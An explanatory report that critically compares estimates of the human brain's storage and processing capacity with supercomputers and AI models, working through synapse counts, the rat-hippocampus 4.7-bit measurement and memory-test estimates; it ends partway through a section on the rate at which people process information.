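# Human Brain Capacity, Supercomputers and Data Centres, and Whether Hardware Scale Explains AI Progress

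## What is being compared: storage, speed and ability

Writers on science and technology often compare the human brain with large computers on storage and speed. The most common storage figure for the brain is 2.5 petabytes, or 2.5 million gigabytes. *Ученые наконец подсчитали, сколько информации способен хранить человеческий мозг* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Российская газета, equates this with 20,000 smartphones of 128 gigabytes each. Pavilons (2026), in *We are a catalogue of billions of bits of data*, a column in a Canadian local paper, describes a 2-petabyte Yahoo computing centre as 20% smaller than a brain. Speed comparisons usually use El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. Science ABC's *The Human Brain Vs. Supercomputers… Which One Wins?* puts the brain at roughly 10^18 operations a second and El Capitan at 1.8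 × 10^18, and calls them "neck-and-neck".

Such comparisons raise the questions of whether machines and people differ in raw power or in something else, and whether artificial intelligence has progressed mainly because its builders added hardware. In this report, *capacity* means how much a system can store, or compute per second, regardless of what it is used for, and *capability* means which tasks the system can do and how well.

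The numbers are also less certain than they appear. Pavilons gives a lower estimate for the brain too, 10 to 100 terabytes (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes). On that estimate, the Yahoo centre has 20 to 200 times the capacity of a brain, rather than 20% less.

### Neurons and synapses

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. Riaz's *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* explains that a neuron receives signals from its neighbours and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when their combined effect crosses a threshold. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron signals to another. Its strength is how much a spike on one side affects the neuron on the other. Strength varies between synapses and changes with experience. Neuroscientists think these strengths hold much of long-term memory, so most estimates of the brain's storage begin with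 a count of synapses.

Even the number of neurons is uncertain. For years the accepted figure was 100 billion, which had no clear study behind it. Its replacement, 86 billion, comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that those four brains give a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. The only other whole-brain count Goriely found used the same technique on five elderly women and gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges barely touch, and nobody has a good explanation. Still, an error of a third is minor in a comparison with computers.

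The number of synapses is less certain. The best counts cover only the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in five young men, with a standard deviation of 17%. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives about 150 trillion. But AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, records a published count of 60 trillion for the cerebral cortex, which is nearly the same tissue.

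BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* cites an average of 7,000 synapses for each of some 20 billion neocortical neurons. Multiplying 7,000 by all 86 billion neurons in the brain gives about 600 trillion synapses, which is too high because most of the other neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, that each receive only a handful of connections. AI Impacts puts the whole brain at 180 to 320 trillion. Other estimates range more widely, and between 10^14 and 10^15 is a fair summary.

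### Bits, bytes and two kinds of computer memory

A bit is a single choice between two options, written 0 or 1. A byte is eight bits, enough to tell 256 different states apart. The 10-to-100-terabyte estimate for the brain comes from a very short calculation, which AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* sets out: 100 billion neurons, times 1,000 synapses each, times one byte per synapse, makes 100 terabytes. With its own synapse count, AI Impacts gets 180 to 320 terabytes by the same rule, yet it keeps 10 to 100 as its best guess because that is the common view among computational neuroscientists. The weak link is the byte. Computer designers settled on eight bits for their own convenience, and the calculation borrows their unit without any measurement of a synapse. (The 2.5-petabyte figure goes back to a magazine answer by the psychologist Paul Reber, Reber, in *What Is the Memory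 Capacity of the Human Brain?*, and has a different and shakier basis.)

A computer's storage can mean its working memory or its disks. Working memory holds whatever the processors are using. It is fast and expensive, and it normally loses its contents when the power goes off. Disks are slower, but they hold far more and keep their contents without power. El Capitan has about 6.1 petabytes of working memory, according to LLNL's *Reference Systems*, so a 2.5-petabyte brain would fit into it twice without using any disks.

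Neither a computer's processor nor its memory is a good match for a brain on its own, because the brain doesn't separate the two. An ordinary computer does, and every calculation means moving data between them. In the brain, as Riaz points out, the strength of a synapse is both a stored value and part of the processing. The synapse count is therefore usually used to estimate both the brain's storage and its speed, and any error in the count makes both estimates wrong.

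### Operations per second

The standard measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. One FLOP is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s.

FLOP also differ in precision. A number stored in 64 bits has about 16 significant decimal digits, while one stored in 16 bits has only three or four, but chips can process 16-bit numbers much faster. Weather models and nuclear simulations often need 64 bits, but neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, mostly do not.

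El Capitan's measured speed depends heavily on the test. It runs at about 1.8 exaflop/s on Linpack, the 64-bit test that decides the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. It reaches 16.7 exaflop/s on a test that allows lower precision for much of the work, according to IT-Online's account of the June 2026 results. On a third test, where the machine spends most of its time fetching data rather than calculating, TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists it at 17.41 petaflop/s. The highest of these speeds is about 960 times the lowest. The order of machines also changes with the test. The Chinese system LineShine took first place on Linpack from El Capitan in June 2026, but it has less than half of El Capitan's speed at mixed precision, and Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* concludes that it is not a world leader for training AI.

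The brain's figure is even less exact, because neurons do not perform floating-point operations. NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post by the engineer Advait Madhavan, contains a well-known statement that the brain does the equivalent of an exaflop/s on 20 watts. When a reader asked in the comments what "equivalent" meant, Madhavan replied that researchers' estimates run from 10^15 to 10^18 and that the calculations are "back of the envelope". The "neck-and-neck" comparison therefore depends on using the highest estimate. With the lowest, El Capitan would be equivalent to about 1,800 brains.

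Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, which summarises an investigation by Joe Carlsmith, likens matching the brain with a computer to building a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can sensibly ask how many bricks would be enough to do the steel bridge's job, but asking how many bricks it is "equivalent" to makes little sense until you say what you want to know. Carlsmith therefore asks only how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to do the tasks a brain does. He concludes that 10^15 is more likely than not enough, and that more than 10^21, six orders of magnitude higher, is unlikely to be needed.

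### Parameters, training and pretraining loss

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters set how strongly one unit of the network affects another, so they are the closest thing a model has to synapse strengths. At 16 bits each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes.

Training sets a model's parameters. The network makes a prediction, then a procedure measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This is repeated an enormous number of times. Running the model afterwards means using the finished parameters to produce answers. Training takes far more computing because it runs the network over and over and also has to calculate the adjustments. Open Philanthropy notes that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, trained on about five million games. Playing one game with the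 trained program requires only the computing for that game.

The units also differ, and people often confuse them. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while speed is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. A computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Comparing El Capitan's speed with a brain's is relevant to whether the machine could *run* something as able as a brain, but it does not establish what it would take to produce such a system.

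Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Pretraining loss is the average error of these predictions on text the model has not seen, calculated as the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. If a model always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter, its loss would be 2 bits, the same uncertainty as a fair choice among four options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text, because people do not write predictably enough. Models with lower loss are generally more capable, but loss measures how well a model predicts text, not which tasks it can do.

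### Four quantities in one comparison

With these terms in hand, one can see that popular comparisons run together four separate things:

- the number of storage sites, such as synapses, parameters or cells on a memory chip
- the information that someone could recover from those sites, in bits
- the number of operations per second
- performance on tasks, which has no common unit and which one can only test task by task

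The number of storage sites in the brain can easily differ from the amount of recoverable information. AI Impacts notes that not all synapses appear to store information, that some information may lie outside synapses, and that synapses do not seem to be independent of one another. If two synapses always strengthen and weaken together, counting both counts the same information twice. Reber gives a precise figure of "2.5 petabytes", but says in the same short answer that "we do not know how to measure the size of a memory".

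People also confuse what a brain stores with the space needed to describe a brain. Researchers from Harvard and Google imaged one cubic millimetre of human brain, and the pictures alone took 1.4 petabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Full scan of 1 cubic millimeter of brain tissue took 1.4 petabytes* scales this up to 1.6 zettabytes (1.6 million petabytes) of images for a whole brain. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, estimated how much space a list of the brain's connections would need. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes five bytes, and identifying one of its connection points takes two. A synapse joins two neurons, so its entry takes 14 bytes. The total ranges from 0.14 to 95 petabytes, depending on which neuron and synapse counts are used and whether the list also gives positions and sizes. Because the 14-byte entry records which neurons connect but not how strongly,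 this total measures something different from the byte-per-synapse estimate, which allows for connection strength but ignores the wiring.

Activity can also be mistaken for storage. Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* recounts an early estimate by the mathematician John von Neumann of 10^20 bits, or 12,500 petabytes. Von Neumann added up all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, but the brain need not store every impulse it carries, just as a telephone line does not store the calls that pass through it.

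The most important distinction is between all these capacities and performance on tasks. A one-terabyte disk filled with the results of coin tosses, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, holds eight trillion bits of information, the most it can hold, because the sequence has no pattern that would let a compression program shorten it. Anyone can read back every bit, but the disk's contents can't perform any task. A simple program that plays chess fits into a few kilobytes, less than a hundred-millionth of the same disk.

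Speed figures likewise don't measure whether a computation is useful. In the Linpack test, a machine solves a huge system of equations with random coefficients, and nobody has any use for the solution. The machine really does reach the measured exaflop/s, but the figure would be the same if it were doing valuable work at that speed.

For this reason the neuroscientist Dean Burnett, in *This article is more powerful than the human brain* (2025), objects to the phrase "more powerful than the human brain". He observes that if power means watts, any working AI system passed the brain's 20 watts long ago, and that if it means "smarter", whoever makes the claim has to specify at which tasks.

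### Two views of what capacity is worth

Capacity still matters. A computer with too little memory cannot hold a large model, and one that is too slow cannot train it in a practical amount of time. The dispute is over how much of AI capability hardware explains.

One view is that capability follows from scale once there are general learning methods, which work on many kinds of data without a programmer spelling out each task. The classic objection to comparing hardware with brains is that a computer also needs the right software, which might be extremely hard to write. Open Philanthropy accepts this objection but adds that machine learning changes how much it matters, because training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. Hardware then helps create the program as well as run it, and more hardware can produce a better program. Madhavan likewise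 attributes the power of modern networks to their size and interconnection, with many imprecise units compensating for one another's errors. Someone who holds this view can accept everything said about the disk of coin tosses, because the disk has no learning method and the view doesn't claim that hardware is enough without one.

The other view is that methods, data and organisation determine how much a given capacity can achieve. Training needs data as well as computing power, and two methods can get very different results from the same number of FLOP. Human memory offers some support for this view. In Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, Reber said that any analysis of neuron numbers will suggest a tremendous capacity, but that capacity is not the reason people forget things. This is decent evidence that storage does not limit human memory.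 It is weaker evidence about AI, where builders can test the effect of hardware directly by changing the amount they use.

Hardly anyone holds either view in its pure form, and the disagreement is about how much hardware contributes compared with methods and data. One way to judge this would be to compare two imaginary groups of AI developers, one with the hardware of 2026 but the methods and datasets of 2016, and the other with the reverse. If the group with the old hardware would be further behind today, then a machine's capacity is a good guide to how near it is to human ability, though the computing power available for training would matter more than the speed at which the machine runs. If the group with the old methods and data would be further behind, a machine could exceed the brain in both storage and speed and still be unable to do most of what a person does.

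## The petabyte estimate from rat synapses

The byte-per-synapse estimate uses a unit from computing. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol et al., 2015) replaced that byte with a measured value, 4.7 bits per synapse in the rat hippocampus. News reports then used the study to claim that a human brain stores a petabyte. The measurement is careful, but multiplying it by realistic synapse counts gives a total five to ten times smaller.

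### Pairs of synapses with the same history

The hippocampus is a brain region that helps form new memories of facts and events. A neuron there sends signals along a thin cable, the axon, and receives them on branches, the dendrites. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs on the dendrites. When a synapse gets stronger, the head of its spine grows, so the team used the head's volume as a measure of strength.

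Live Science's *The Human Brain's Memory Could Store the Entire Internet* describes how the team measured the volumes. They preserved a sliver of hippocampus, sliced it with a diamond knife, imaged the slices with an electron microscope and spent a year tracing the cells by hand. They stacked the outlines into a three-dimensional model of a block measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. Bartol said 20 such blocks would fit across a human hair. The block held 449 synapses, and 287 spines lay completely inside it. The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.

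A wide range of synapse sizes can store information only to the extent that each synapse's history, rather than chance, determines its size. To measure how precisely it does, the team used a natural experiment in which one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same incoming spikes and are exposed to the same activity in the receiving neuron. If history determines size, the two should match, and any mismatch measures the noise.

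The paired spines matched closely in volume. For each pair, the team calculated the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean. The median CV was 0.083. For 127 pairs in which one axon contacted two different dendrites, it was 0.39, no better than for spines picked at random. Spines on the same dendrite but with different axons did not match either, so being neighbours alone does not explain the similarity.

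These findings rest on 17 pairs, ten from the block and seven from two other rats. The team estimated the probability of such a close match among 17 random pairs at one in 5,000, which is good evidence that the effect is real but much weaker evidence for the exact value of 0.083. They left out a group of three spines because all three shared one large swelling on an axon, whereas no swelling in the other cases served more than two. The middle spine was clearly larger than its neighbours, perhaps because the three competed for supplies. The team reported that including the group would not change the estimate much.

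### From the variation to 4.7 bits

Two strengths count as different only if an observer could tell them apart despite the noise. To count the distinguishable strengths, the team used signal detection theory, which measures how reliably noisy signals can be told apart. Suppose a synapse's history sets a target size. The actual sizes then form a bell curve around that target, with a standard deviation of 8.3% of the mean. The team lined up such curves from the smallest spine to the largest and let neighbouring curves overlap by 31%. This matches a common convention in perception experiments, which requires an observer to be right 69% of the time.

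With that overlap, each curve's centre is about two standard deviations, or 17%, above the one before. Multiplying 1.17 by itself 26 times gives roughly 60, so 26 strengths fit into the 60-fold range. Storing one of 26 strengths takes log2(26) bits, which is about 4.7 because 2 to the power of 4.7 is about 26. For comparison, *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) explains that some AI hardware now stores each parameter in four bits, which allows 16 values.

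The 69% figure is arbitrary, but changing it has little effect on the number of bits. At 76%, the team got 23 strengths and 4.5 bits. Doubling the number of strengths would add only one bit, because bits grow with the logarithm of that number.

In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed the same block with a different method. The old method assumed that the strengths fill the whole range without gaps, which made it sensitive to extreme values. When they added one very large spine from an earlier dataset, the count rose from 26 to 39. The new method sorts the spine heads by size and adds them to a bin, starting with the smallest, until the CV between the smallest and the newest exceeds the median for the matched pairs. It then starts another bin. This gave 24 bins, and adding the very large spine raised the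 number only to 25.

If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse would hold log2(24) = 4.59 bits. But the most common size accounts for 36 of the 288 spines, three times an equal share. When some sizes are more common than others, a synapse's size is easier to guess and so carries less information. Samavat and colleagues took this into account and calculated 4.1 bits, as much as 17 equally common sizes would give.

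The median CV is 0.12 in the new paper, up from 0.083, probably mostly because of a change in formula rather than a loss of precision. Samavat and colleagues used the small-sample standard deviation, which for a pair of values is 1.41 times as large as the simple version. Under this formula, a CV of 0.12 means that the two spines in a typical pair differed by about 17% in volume. The "eight percent" in news reports is closer to the distance of each spine from the pair's average.

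The reanalysis is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it is not a replication because it used the ten pairs from the original block. Its standard error is also large, at ±5.4 sizes.

### From one synapse to a whole brain

AI Impacts estimates that the human brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain's total capacity would be 0.85 to 1.5 × 10^15 bits, or 0.11 to 0.19 petabytes. At 4.1 bits, it would be 0.09 to 0.16 petabytes. Even 10^15 synapses, the top of the range in the literature, would give only 0.59 petabytes at 4.7 bits each. A full petabyte would take 1.7 × 10^15 synapses.

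The petabyte estimate comes from the Salk Institute's 2016 press release, *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*. The release quotes Terry Sejnowski, one of the 2015 paper's senior authors, as putting the brain's capacity at "at least a petabyte", ten times the conservative estimates, but it gives no calculation. The figure isn't part of the paper's argument, and the plain-language summary suggests only that earlier estimates may be too low "by an order of magnitude".

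The most likely explanation is that someone multiplied the usual 100 terabytes by ten. If so, they made two mistakes. First, the factor of ten applies to the number of synapse sizes, not to bits. Bartol states in the release that there are ten times more sizes than people had thought, and Scientific American reports that earlier measurements had distinguished only three: small, medium and large. Going from three sizes to 26 is a ninefold increase, but it only triples the number of bits, from 1.6 to 4.7. The second, worse mistake is overlooking that the 100-terabyte figure is already based on eight bits per synapse, enough for 256 strengths. Replacing the assumed eight bits with the measured 4.7 would lower the estimate to 59 terabytes.

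Alternatively, Salk may have started from 10^15 synapses and rounded 0.59 petabytes up to one, though that would not justify "at least". A second release, Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), quotes Sejnowski repeating that the brain can store ten times more than previously thought, although the new paper had slightly lowered the estimate of bits per synapse.

Popular Science's *The Human Brain Could Store 10 Times More Memories Than Previously Thought* first gave 4.7 *bytes* per synapse and later corrected the figure to bits. The article also reports another neuroscientist's estimate of three to five petabytes. That estimate may also confuse bits with bytes, since a quadrillion synapses at 4.7 bits each would hold 4.7 petabits, but the article doesn't explain how the neuroscientist calculated it.

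Research papers have also made mistakes with the number. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a synapse 4.7 distinguishable states instead of 4.7 bits. That would be only 2.2 bits, but the paper still adopts 10^15 bytes for the brain. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses per neuron and 4.7 bits per synapse to get 2.8 × 10^15 bits, or 0.35 petabytes. It uses the bits correctly but counts far too many synapses, because it applies the neocortex's average of 7,000 per neuron to the whole brain.

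### The older and larger figures

Reber's estimate of 2.5 petabytes dates from 2010, so it isn't based on the rat study. Reber starts with one billion neurons (the real number is closer to 86 billion) and 1,000 connections for each, which makes a trillion connections. Reber then says that neurons combine so that each helps with many memories, "exponentially increasing" the capacity to around 2.5 petabytes. Reber gives no calculation for getting from a trillion connections to 2.5 petabytes, which would require 20,000 bits per connection.

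The appeal to combinations is mistaken because the number of possible patterns is not the amount of information stored. Ten switches can form 1,024 patterns, but they can only be in one at a time, and recording which one takes ten bits. Combining neurons likewise produces an astronomical number of possible patterns, but their total capacity in bits is still only the sum of their individual capacities.

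Von Neumann's count of nerve impulses, from *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), is another 5,000 times larger, and Merkle thinks it is almost certainly too high as an estimate of memory.

To help judge these totals, the last column below divides each one by 180 to 320 trillion synapses to show how much each synapse would have to hold.

| Source of the figure | Basis | Petabytes | Bits needed per synapse |
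|---|---|---|---|
| Common estimate | One byte for each of 10^14 synapses | 0.1 | 2.5 to 4.4 |
| Bartol and colleagues, extrapolated | 26 distinguishable strengths | 0.11 to 0.19 | 4.7 |
| Salk press release | No calculation given | 1 | 25 to 44 |
| Reber | Neurons combine | 2.5 | 63 to 111 |
| Von Neumann | Nerve impulses in a lifetime | 12,500 | 310,000 to 560,000 |

The common estimate is close to the extrapolation from rats only because it is based on too few synapses and too many bits per synapse, and the two errors nearly cancel. The petabyte would require at least 25 bits per synapse, or more than 30 million distinguishable strengths, and nobody has measured anything near that many.

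### What the extrapolation assumes

Multiplying 4.7 bits by the number of synapses in a human brain assumes they all store as much as the synapses in one layer of the rat hippocampus. Bartol and colleagues offer some support for this, pointing to a reconstruction of mouse cortex in which matched pairs were also similar in size. But Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used published spine measurements from several mammals, including humans, and found only 2 to 3 bits per spine in volume and surface area. That would put a human brain at about 45 to 120 terabytes. They estimated the noise from molecular fluctuations rather than from matched pairs, so the difference in method may explain some of the gap. Spine length gave 4 to 5 bits, but it is probably a poor guide to synaptic strength, since the length of the spine's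 neck did not match well within Bartol's pairs.

The figure can also change within one region. *Temporal dynamics of learning-promoted synaptic diversity in CA1 pyramidal neurons* cites evidence that long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses after intense activity, increases synapses' storage capacity in another part of the hippocampus.

The estimate also uses size as a stand-in for strength. The head of a spine grows along with the contact area and the number of vesicles, the packets of chemical messenger on the other side. Size is therefore a good proxy on average, but the receiving neuron may not respond differently to each of the 26 sizes. Bartol and colleagues mention a study of the neocortex that measured the release of messenger instead of size. It also found that matched synapses were similar, but the variability was about ten times greater, which would leave only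 a handful of distinguishable strengths.

Some experiments suggest even fewer states. *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* cites cases in which a synapse's strength switched between two levels, with no intermediate levels. Samavat and colleagues, however, conclude that their data rule out simple on/off switches. Both results could hold if a synapse's size varies more finely than its effect on the neuron. In that case, 4.7 bits would overstate what a synapse contributes to memory. *From generative AI to the brain* describes the number of states as still debated.

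Synapses are also unreliable. A spike often releases no messenger at all, so a single spike is weak evidence of the synapse's strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it takes to average out this randomness. If a synapse releases messenger with probability p, the number is (1 − p) / (p × CV^2). For p = 0.1 and a CV of 0.083, that is 1,306 spikes, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second or 52 seconds at 25 per second. For p = 0.5 and the same CV, it is 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes at one per second. These are minimum times, because the formula ignores other kinds of noise.

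To explain how an unreliable synapse can reach such a precise size, the team proposed that it could average its activity over several minutes. Salk's 2016 release quotes Bartol as saying that synapses move up or down a size every 2 to 20 minutes, but the study could not have observed this because the tissue was preserved. The same randomness must also affect recall. People can often recognise a face within a second, which is too fast for a neuron to read 4.7 bits from any single synapse. The neuron has to pool signals from many synapses, and synapses that duplicate one another for reliability don't each store different information.

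Simple multiplication counts every synapse as independent, but the matched pairs show that some are not. The two synapses in a pair have the same strength, which is why they are evidence for precision, so together they store about 4.7 bits rather than 9.4. According to the Salk release, such double connections occur about 10% of the time in the hippocampus, which would make only a small difference. Nobody knows how much other redundancy there is. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* simply divides by ten to allow for it. This reduces its initial 5 to 10 bits per synapse to about one, giving 10^15 bits, or 0.125 petabytes, for 10^15 synapses.

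The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only synapse strength and the brain may store information elsewhere. Samavat and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound because chemical and structural changes could add to it. The choice of which neurons to connect also holds information. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* argues that this could exceed the information held in synapse strengths, because a new synapse has so many possible targets. Recording a choice of one target out of 1,000, for example, takes ten bits. Adding ten bits to every synapse would bring the human total to 0.33 to 0.59 petabytes, still less than one petabyte. Storage inside cells could in principle make up the difference, but there is no measurement of it to include.

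### How much a network can retrieve

Even if every synapse does have 26 independent strengths, 4.7 bits per synapse is the most that those strengths can store. An ideal observer could read all of it by inspecting each synapse directly, but a brain has to recover a memory through the firing of neurons, each of which adds up signals from thousands of synapses. The network may therefore be able to retrieve far less.

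Theorists have studied this gap in attractor networks, which are simplified models of memory. Each memory is a pattern of active and inactive neurons. Learning adjusts the synapses to make the pattern stable, so that a network starting from a damaged or partial version settles into the complete one. All the memories share the same synapses, so each new one interferes with the others, and recall fails beyond a certain number of memories.

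In the best-known version, the Hopfield model, the number of patterns the network can store is about 0.138 times the number of neurons, according to *An attractor neural network architecture with an ultra high information capacity* (2015). A network of 1,000 neurons has about a million connections and can store 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or about 0.14 bits per synapse. Yet the connection strengths in this model can take any value, so an ideal observer could in theory read unlimited information from each one. Better learning rules increase storage, but the same paper cites a mathematical limit, the Gardner bound, of 2 bits per synapse for networks of this type, even with unlimited precision.

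Extra synaptic strengths can therefore add little capacity. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) compares the Hopfield model with a version in which each synapse has only two states. The two-state version can store 0.10 patterns per neuron, about 70% of the original model's 0.14. *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses* (2008), however, finds conditions under which information grows in proportion to the number of states. But in that model the information per synapse also falls as a neuron receives more inputs, and real neurons receive thousands.

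Recent simulations give similar values. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) compares several rules by which a synapse could learn using only the activity of the two neurons it connects. The best result was 0.64 bits per adjustable weight, at a memory load where the network recalled half the patterns without error. The paper contrasts this with the roughly 5 bits from the rat study.

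Treating the whole brain as such a network is crude, but it gives 3 to 6 terabytes at 0.14 bits per synapse and 45 to 80 terabytes at the Gardner bound. These figures depend on the models, and the brain may well have better ways to store and retrieve memories. *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval* notes that researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that memory networks are limited to a fraction of a bit per synapse. Networks that also store information in their wiring could hold more.

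A memory store of fixed size doesn't necessarily hold everything a person learns in a lifetime. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* explains that new memories gradually overwrite old ones in networks whose synapses have a maximum and minimum strength. Real synapses have such limits, so counting their possible strengths can't determine how much a person still remembers. Researchers have tried to estimate that with memory tests instead.

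## How much people remember, measured by memory tests

Memory tests measure what people can retrieve from memory, so they need no assumptions about synapses. Estimates of lifetime memory based on what people retain or take in range from about a hundred megabytes to a few gigabytes. That is tens of thousands to a million times less than the 110 to 190 terabytes implied by 4.7 bits per synapse.

### Landauer's two bits per second

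The best-known estimate comes from *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) by Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research. As Merkle explains, Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future. You can calculate how much information the line carried by comparing what went in with what came out later.

Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. The experimenters tested them minutes to days later, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect a memory too vague to describe. Many experiments also tested people who had not studied the material. Anyone can guess some answers, so the difference between the two groups' scores showed how much the first group had remembered. Dividing the amount remembered by the study time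 gave close to two bits per second, whatever the material.

A person who learned two bits per second for 16 hours a day would accumulate 2.9 × 10^9 bits, or about 370 megabytes, over 70 years. Landauer's own total was somewhat over 10^9 bits, which Merkle considers accurate only to within a factor of ten. The calculation assumes that people learn at the laboratory rate all day and never forget what they still knew when tested, but they will forget some of it. *Semantic memory content in permastore*, a study of Spanish learned at school, found that knowledge fell exponentially for three to six years and then stayed level for up to 30.

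*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that Landauer also used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and calculated that the sound of each word takes 30 to 50 bits. It also reports that all of Landauer's estimates were on the order of 10^9 bits. Words alone can't account for much of that, since even 100,000 words at 50 bits each would take only 5 million bits.

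Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult has learned 12.5 million bits of information about English. Word meanings account for 12 million of these bits, a number they got by assuming 40,000 words and idioms and giving each meaning one bit in each of 300 dimensions. Grammar accounts for only about 700 bits. The figure for meanings is a guess based on a very simplified theory of meaning, but even the top of their range for the whole language is about 5 megabytes.

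### From a test score to a number of bits

The picture experiments best show how a test score is converted into bits. In Landauer's model, the brain gives every picture a random code of *b* bits. In the test, a person sees one old picture and one new one and has to pick the old one. The old picture always matches a code in memory. If the new picture also matches one, the person guesses and is wrong half the time.

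Suppose someone has seen *n* pictures and chooses correctly with probability *p*. Because half of all guesses are lucky, the chance that a new picture matches a code in memory is twice the error rate, or 2(1 − *p*). The chance that it matches nothing is therefore 2*p* − 1. With 2^*b* possible codes, that chance also equals (1 − 1/2^*b*)^*n*. Solving for *b* gives:

*b* = −log2[1 − (2*p* − 1)^(1/*n*)]

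For 2,500 pictures and a score of 92%, the error rate is 8%. If guesses are right half the time, 16% of new pictures must share a code with an old one. This requires about 14,300 possible codes, or log2(14,300) = 13.8 bits per picture.

If the model describes memory well, experiments of different sizes should give similar code lengths. Landauer found 10.0 bits for 20 pictures at 99% correct and 10.2 bits for 400 pictures at 86%. In a much larger experiment, Standing's *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973), people scored 83%, which works out at 14.6 bits. The code length therefore grows by less than half while the number of pictures grows 500-fold. Standing showed each picture for 5 seconds with a gap of 0.6 seconds, so 14.6 bits per picture is 2.6 bits per second, not far from Landauer's two.

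### Memory for 2,500 objects

In Standing's experiment, the new picture was usually nothing like the old one, so someone who remembered only that they had seen a wedding could easily reject a picture of a beach. *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) tested how much detail people keep.

Fourteen adults spent five and a half hours looking at pictures of 2,500 objects, almost all of different kinds, for three seconds each. The researchers told them to remember every detail, but not which objects would come up in the test. After a ten-minute break, each person chose between an old and a new picture 300 times. The new picture could differ from the old one in three ways:

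| New picture | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A different kind of object | 92.5% |
| Another object of the same kind | 87.6% |
| The same object in another state or pose | 87.2% |

While viewing the pictures, people also had to press a key whenever one appeared a second time. They caught about 80% of repeats even when the first showing was 1,023 pictures and roughly two hours earlier, and they rarely pressed the key by mistake.

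Brady and colleagues used Landauer's model to get 13.8 bits for the kind of object, as in the calculation above. They added two bits for telling apart objects of the same kind. Two bits give four codes, so a new teacup has a one-in-four chance of having the same code as the old one. When the codes match, people have to guess and are wrong half the time, which gives a 12.5% error rate, close to the actual result. Another two bits for the object's state bring the total to 17.8 bits per picture, enough for about 228,000 codes.

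They call this a lower bound, because more questions might reveal more details. But they warn against adding bits for every new question, because the answers overlap. If the test comparing objects of the same kind and the test of an object's state shared half their information, the total would fall to 16.8 bits.

More basically, these bits don't describe the pictures. The model gives the same code length for remembering 80% of 100 landscapes as for 80% of 100 coloured letters. The figure of 13.8 bits also isn't strictly the minimum for the basic test. A machine could get exactly the same score by keeping a list of all 14,300 codes and marking each one "seen" or "not seen", which takes 14,300 bits in total, or 5.7 bits per picture. People could often say which details had helped them choose, though, so their memories held more than such a list would.

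At 17.8 bits each, the 2,500 pictures take up 5.6 kilobytes. The experiment is strong evidence that people remember far more detail than psychologists had assumed, at least for a few hours and for objects that are easy to tell apart. But 2,500 pictures came nowhere near filling memory, so the result is a poor measure of its total capacity.

### Ten bits per second

The rate at which people take in information also sets an upper limit on how much they can remember. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second.

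The main example is a typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, which puts the typist's rate at about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which suggests that they rely on this predictability.

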